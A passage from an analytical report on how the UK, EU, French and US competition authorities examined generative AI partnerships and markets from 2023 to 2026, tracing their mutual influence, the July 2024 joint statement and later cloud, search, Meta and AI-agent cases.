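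The CMA also decided it could not review three other partnerships. Linklaters' *The rise of ‘intelligent’ partnerships* reports that Microsoft's stake in Mistral would be less than 1% and that the companies' other agreements did not make Mistral dependent on Microsoft. Amazon's partnership with Anthropic did not meet the turnover or share of supply tests. The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* found that Google had no material influence over Anthropic.

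The partnerships kept changing after these decisions. When Amazon announced its second investment in Anthropic in November 2024, Anthropic named Amazon its primary training partner, but it continued to buy from other companies. In October 2025 it announced plans to use up to a million of Google's AI chips. A month later it committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, which agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic.

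Microsoft and OpenAI announced new terms on 28 October 2025. OpenAI had reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, and Microsoft held about 27% of it. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on new computing capacity, and OpenAI committed to spend another $250 billion on Azure. In February 2026 Amazon announced it would invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI.

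These deals eased the concern that a developer might be stuck with one cloud provider, but they also made the spending commitments far larger and gave Microsoft and Amazon financial interests in both developers the FTC had studied.

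## How the inquiries influenced one another and what followed

The CMA published its first report almost four months before any of the other three authorities opened an inquiry, so all three could read it before choosing their questions. Several of the authorities' later texts cite one another, and officials met repeatedly. But a citation shows only that one authority's staff knew of another's work, and they might have reached the same conclusion without it.

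### Citations and meetings

The European Commission left the clearest record of how the other inquiries influenced its work. Kowalski and colleagues wrote that their policy brief had benefited from exchanges with the French, Hungarian, Portuguese and UK competition authorities and with the FTC. Their footnotes cite both the CMA and the French opinion on the list of key inputs, the advantages of companies active at several levels of the supply chain, economies of scale, network effects from user feedback, the integration of AI into a company's other products, and partnerships. On public supercomputers, they cite only the French opinion. Their sources on the difficulty of switching cloud providers are the French cloud opinion of June 2023 and working papers from the CMA's separate cloud investigation.

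Most of these footnotes begin with "See also". The staff based their five competition risks on the responses to their own consultation and on the Commission's continuing market investigations, and cited other authorities' work as additional support. The citations therefore show agreement about how the industry works but give little reason to think that the Commission borrowed its legal theories. The staff also cited another early source, the Portuguese authority's November 2023 paper on generative AI, usually alongside the CMA.

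The French authority and the Commission were in direct contact. According to Vandenborre's *European Commission Workshop on Competition in Generative AI*, Benoît Cœuré, the president of the Autorité de la concurrence, presented its opinion at a Commission workshop on 28 June 2024, the day it was published. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, also spoke there. She already had her own concerns, including tying, blocked access to inputs and obstacles to switching, and the Commission had sent formal information requests to large technology companies in March. The published opinion cannot have prompted her concerns or the requests, although officials may have discussed drafts or early findings in private.

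Three months later the Autorité invited Vestager to its own webinar on generative AI, where she presented the results of the policy brief published eleven days earlier. In the *Speech by EVP Margrethe Vestager at the webinar on generative AI* (2024), she grouped the Commission's concerns into control of inputs, control of distribution, and acquisitions that remove a young competitor.

The CMA's influence on the French opinion is harder to show. The summary of the Autorité de la concurrence's *Opinion 24-A-05 of 28 June 2024* (2024) does not mention the CMA, but summaries rarely include citations. It does refer to the authority's own cloud opinion, which had described cloud credits and technical lock-in almost three months before the CMA's first report, so the authority did not need the CMA's findings on those subjects.

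The FTC's staff report lists foreign inquiries into AI partnerships, including the CMA's merger cases, the Commission's review of Microsoft and OpenAI, and the French inquiry. It describes these inquiries without adopting their conclusions. FTC staff also cited the CMA's initial report when explaining how pre-training data differs from fine-tuning data, a textbook point they could have taken from many other sources.

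The FTC's orders covered anything the companies had told other governments, so Microsoft could also have given the FTC documents it had written for the CMA. The published report does not identify any such document.

### The joint statement of July 2024

The CMA's influence is easiest to see in a text it wrote with others. On 23 July 2024, the heads of four agencies set out a shared position in their *Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products*. Vestager signed for the Commission, Sarah Cardell for the CMA, Lina Khan for the FTC and Jonathan Kanter for the US Department of Justice, which shares enforcement of US competition law with the FTC.

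The statement named three risks, in the same order as the CMA's update paper of April 2024.

| Subject | CMA, April 2024 | Joint statement, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Companies that control key inputs might restrict access to them | A few companies could exploit bottlenecks and gain too much influence over how AI develops |
| Existing market power | Powerful companies might use their existing products to limit the choice of models | Large digital companies could extend their power or protect it from AI, including through distribution |
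| Partnerships | Partnerships might strengthen the same companies' positions across the supply chain | Large companies could use partnerships and investments to weaken or absorb competitors |
| Principles | Access, diversity, choice, fair dealing, transparency, accountability | Fair dealing, interoperability, choice |

Some of the wording also matches. The CMA had warned about partnerships "involving key players", and the heading of the statement's third risk refers to arrangements "involving key players". Two of the statement's three principles share their names with CMA principles. The third, interoperability (the ability of different products to work together), had been part of what the CMA meant by letting customers switch and combine models. The drafters very likely consulted the CMA's paper.

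Vestager and colleagues did, however, drop accountability from the CMA's principles, and they dealt with transparency in a short passage on consumer protection. They added a concern that writers and other content creators might have too few buyers for their work, which would let the buyers force down the price. This looks like an American contribution, since the merger guidelines that the FTC and the Department of Justice issued in December 2023 specifically covered mergers that reduce competition for the work of creators. Vestager and colleagues also warned that algorithms could help competitors fix prices, and that companies might use partnerships to avoid merger control. The statement's spelling is mixed, with "recognise" and "favour" alongside "recognized" and "catalyzing", as one would expect if people from several agencies had worked on it.

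In the statement, the four agencies promised to share their understanding of the issues "as appropriate" and to use their existing powers against these risks before any harm became entrenched. Each agency kept its own powers and made its own decisions, and the statement did not commit any of them to a particular case.

The Commission signed for the EU, and neither France nor any other member state signed. The French authority had published its own, longer list of risks less than four weeks earlier. It took part in the next joint text, a communiqué on competition in AI that the competition authorities and policymakers of the G7 countries adopted in Rome on 3 and 4 October 2024 (Autorité de la concurrence, 2024). The Commission and the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, also attended. The participants discussed control of inputs, companies with power at several levels of the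 supply chain, partnerships, and collusion through algorithms. By then three of the four authorities had published findings and the FTC had collected nearly all of its evidence, so the communiqué records their agreement but cannot have caused it.

The G7 authorities had issued an earlier communiqué on digital competition in November 2023, before the Commission, the FTC and the Autorité opened their inquiries. Ideas could therefore have spread through regular G7 meetings, without any authority taking them from another's report.

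### Why they could have agreed anyway

The authorities were studying the same few companies, often with help from the same people. Google and Mistral both sent representatives to the French authority's hearing on 29 May 2024. A month later, lawyers from both companies sat on the generative AI panel at the Commission's workshop. According to Vandenborre, the panellists broadly agreed that developers needed computing power, good data, investment and skilled staff, so an authority would have heard much the same from any developer it asked.

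Competition officials would probably have worried about tying and self-preferencing in AI even if the CMA had never opened its review. High training costs favour companies with many customers, and a company that owns both the cloud and a model may gain from treating rival models badly. Competition authorities had also spent a decade on similar problems in search engines, app stores and smartphones, including in the Commission's cases against Google.

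Shared conclusions are therefore weak evidence of influence. Influence shows more clearly in shared choices that an authority could easily have made differently, such as the order of the risks in the joint statement or its use of "key players". By this test, the CMA clearly helped to shape the joint statement, but its effect on the French opinion and the FTC report is much less certain.

### The UK after the review

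The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 gave the CMA its main new power, which is to give a company strategic market status in a digital activity and then set rules for its conduct. On 10 October 2025, the CMA designated Google in general search, where it handled over 90% of UK searches. The designation covered AI Overviews and AI Mode, which answer searches in prose, but left out the Gemini chatbot for the time being. In January 2026, the CMA proposed rules for Google, one of which would let publishers keep their content out of these AI answers.

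The cloud services investigation ended on 31 July 2025. The CMA's inquiry group found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of the UK market and that customers had difficulty switching. The group recommended that the CMA consider both companies for strategic market status.

In its April 2024 update paper, the CMA said that its cloud investigation would look at the effect of foundation models, and that it would also consider these models when choosing candidates for strategic market status. The foundation models review gave the CMA a reason to include AI in its cloud and search cases, but it would probably have pursued both anyway. The communications regulator Ofcom had referred the cloud market to the CMA after a study that it began in 2022, and Google's position in search had worried the CMA for years.

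The CMA also returned to AI as a consumer issue in March 2026, when it published a report on AI agents and how they might affect consumers. AI agents are systems that can plan and carry out tasks with little supervision.

### The EU: Meta, Google and the Digital Markets Act

The Commission moved fastest against Meta. In January 2026, Meta stopped rival AI chatbots from using its interface for connecting business services to WhatsApp, which left Meta AI as the only assistant on the service. Italy's competition authority had already ordered Meta to suspend the new terms behind this ban in December 2025.

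Meta replaced the ban with fees. In April 2026 the Commission objected that the fees had the same practical effect as the ban, according to PPC Land, a trade publication on digital marketing. On 9 June it ordered Meta to restore access as an interim measure, which applies while the Commission is still investigating whether the company broke the law. Teresa Ribera, who had succeeded Vestager, said that in fast-moving markets "competition can be lost long before a final decision is adopted".

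The Meta case closely fits a risk described in the 2024 policy brief, that a large company might use its control of distribution to keep out other companies' AI products. The brief did not necessarily lead to the case, since Meta's change of terms was enough by itself to attract attention and the Italian authority acted first.

In December 2025 the Commission also opened an investigation into Google's use of publishers' content and YouTube videos for its AI products. The French authority had already fined Google over related conduct and raised the issue in its 2024 opinion. But publishers had complained directly to the Commission, which gave it another reason to investigate.

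The Commission opened three market investigations into cloud services under the DMA in November 2025. In two of them, it is examining whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should come under the gatekeeper rules. In the third, it is examining whether those rules, which the EU wrote mainly with consumer platforms in mind, would work for cloud services. All three are connected to the French opinion of 2024, in which the Autorité asked the Commission to consider gatekeeper rules for cloud services that sell access to AI models. The investigations are broader than that request, however, and in July 2026 the Autorité was still asking the Commission to look at the marketplaces for models.

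### France: energy and AI agents

France's inquiries are the most explicitly linked to one another. At a press conference in July 2026, the Autorité de la concurrence showed a timeline that put its cloud opinion, its generative AI opinion, a study of energy and its new opinion on AI agents in a single series (*Le fonctionnement concurrentiel du secteur des agents d’intelligence artificielle*, 2026).

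The energy study came out on 17 December 2025. Data centres need electricity and land, and a new one in a congested area can wait five to seven years for a grid connection, according to *French Competition Authority's New Thinking* (Cousin, 2026). A large company could therefore hold back competitors by reserving more capacity than it needs, or by getting better terms from an energy supplier. The authority also thought that developers might compete to make "frugal" models, which use less energy. Customers could compare these models only if companies published reliable figures, so the authority warned against misleading environmental claims and refusals to disclose a model's footprint.

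Cousin called this a first among the big European competition regulators. However, some panellists at the Commission's 2024 workshop had already raised the idea that energy was a key input, and the policy brief mentioned a Microsoft deal for over 10.5 gigawatts of renewable power.

In its *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026* (2026), the Autorité de la concurrence explained that its 2024 opinion had covered the upstream part of the supply chain and that it was now turning to the products people use. It recorded exchanges with the CMA, the FTC, the Commission and the Portuguese, Hungarian and Italian authorities, and it cited the CMA's initial report and update paper. This is firm evidence that the French authority consulted the CMA's work on foundation models, but it came almost three years after the CMA's first report.

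The Autorité de la concurrence used the term "AI agent" broadly, to include ordinary chatbots. It found that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had more than 84% of the world market in May 2026, a figure that PPC Land traces to the data company Sensor Tower. The opinion did not find that any one of the three was dominant, and a combined share cannot establish that. In 2024, the earlier inquiries had treated OpenAI and Anthropic mainly as developers that depended on large technology companies. Two years later both were among the three leaders, and the authority acknowledged that they had got there without controlling the whole supply chain. Both had received billions of dollars from cloud providers, however, so we cannot infer from their success how a developer without such a partner would have fared.

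About 40 parties answered the public consultation, roughly as many as in 2024. This time the authority also put 350 shopping questions to ChatGPT and Gemini through their programming interfaces, then asked 200 follow-up questions to get specific offers and prices. It recorded which websites each system consulted and which it cited.

ChatGPT and Gemini relied on very different sources. ChatGPT consulted Reddit for 87.4% of the initial questions but cited it in only 1.0% of its answers, according to PPC Land. Gemini consulted the price comparison site Idealo for 87.0% of the follow-up questions and the French retailer Cdiscount for 62.5%. A shop that depends on customers from AI agents would struggle to learn why an agent had recommended a competitor.

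The authority warned that the results were not statistically significant. They cover eleven days in May 2026, and an app may behave differently from a programming interface. The authority published its data and code so others can repeat the test. None of the 2023 and 2024 inquiries had offered outsiders anything similar.

The opinion's main argument is that it has become fairly easy to launch an agent but not to expand. A new company can rent a model or download an open one. It then has to find users, while Google can put Gemini on Android phones and Microsoft can put Copilot in Office. Costs also rise with use. According to PPC Land, the opinion cites an estimate that an agent's work on a complex task cost an average of $1.20 in 2026, compared with 4 cents for a single chatbot answer in 2023.

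The authority expected agents to become an important route to online shops. Agents sent French shopping sites less than 5% of their traffic in 2026, but the authority thought this could reach 20% to 25% by 2030. An agent's operator could then favour its own or its partners' services. The technical standards that connect agents to shops raise a similar problem, because Google and OpenAI have each helped develop one.

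The Autorité de la concurrence's *AI agents* makes six recommendations, most of which are for regulators to apply existing law. The authority wanted regulators to watch large companies' investments in competing agent developers, which it had already raised as a concern in 2024. It also asked companies to let users move their data from one agent to another, and to develop shopping standards openly. It preferred guidelines to new legislation, and thought any new rules should come from the EU.

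### The US after the change of administration

The FTC published its staff report three days before Donald Trump returned to office. Trump made Andrew Ferguson, who had dissented from part of the report, the agency's chair. By the end of January 2025, three of the four people who had signed the joint statement had left their posts.

In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan that called for a review of FTC investigations begun under the previous administration, to make sure that they did not "unduly burden AI innovation". The plan did not stop all scrutiny of the companies in the partnership study. Press reports in March 2025 had described a continuing FTC investigation of Microsoft's cloud and AI businesses. The FTC opened that investigation before the staff report came out, so the report cannot have prompted it.

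The FTC used its section 6(b) power on AI again in September 2025, when it ordered seven companies, including Alphabet, Meta and OpenAI, to provide information about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how the companies tested and limited the chatbots' effects on children and teenagers, so this inquiry concerned consumer protection rather than competition between developers.
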